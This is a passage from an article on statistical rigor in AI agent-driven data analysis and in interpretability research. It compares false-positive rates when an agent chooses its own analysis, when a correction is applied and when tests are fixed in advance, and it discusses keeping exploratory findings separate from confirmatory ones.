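| Data | Significant by the agent's own *p*-value | Significant after correction | Significant with a test fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no effect | 98.0% | 5.1% | About 5% expected |
| Real studies with a fake treatment | 97.1% | 5.9% | About 5% expected |
| Simulated, smaller real effect | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Simulated, larger real effect | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

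The correction works well against false positives, but it takes 240 to 640 extra agent runs per analysis and misses many real effects that a test chosen in advance would find. In 19 of 99 simulated datasets with no effect, no fresh copy chose the original analysis, so there was nothing to estimate. The method also assumes that the human wrote the instructions without looking at the data. A researcher who reads the agent's first answer and asks it to try something else reintroduces selection that nobody can replay. If the question is already clear, choosing the test first and having the agent carry it out takes fewer agent runs.

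### Leaving exploration free

Researchers would lose a great deal if they always had to follow these rules. For example, nobody could have preregistered a search for the backup heads in GPT-2 small before Wang and colleagues came across them. Lan and colleagues think interpretability benefited from starting without fixed standards, but they believe the field now has enough experience to begin writing some.

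Vaccaro's template allows unlimited exploratory work as long as researchers label it and keep it separate from confirmatory tests. This seems like the right compromise, because it adds only a sentence to the paper and lets readers treat a surprising circuit or feature as a lead. Strict tests can also produce discoveries. McCann says that missing his thresholds led him to find that independently trained models can compute the same thing in rotated coordinates.

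Labeling a result exploratory is not enough when someone wants to rely on it. A developer who plans to cite such a result in a system card can first commit to the analysis and then repeat it on new prompts. For a patching score like Asiaee's, that may take only a few hundred tests.
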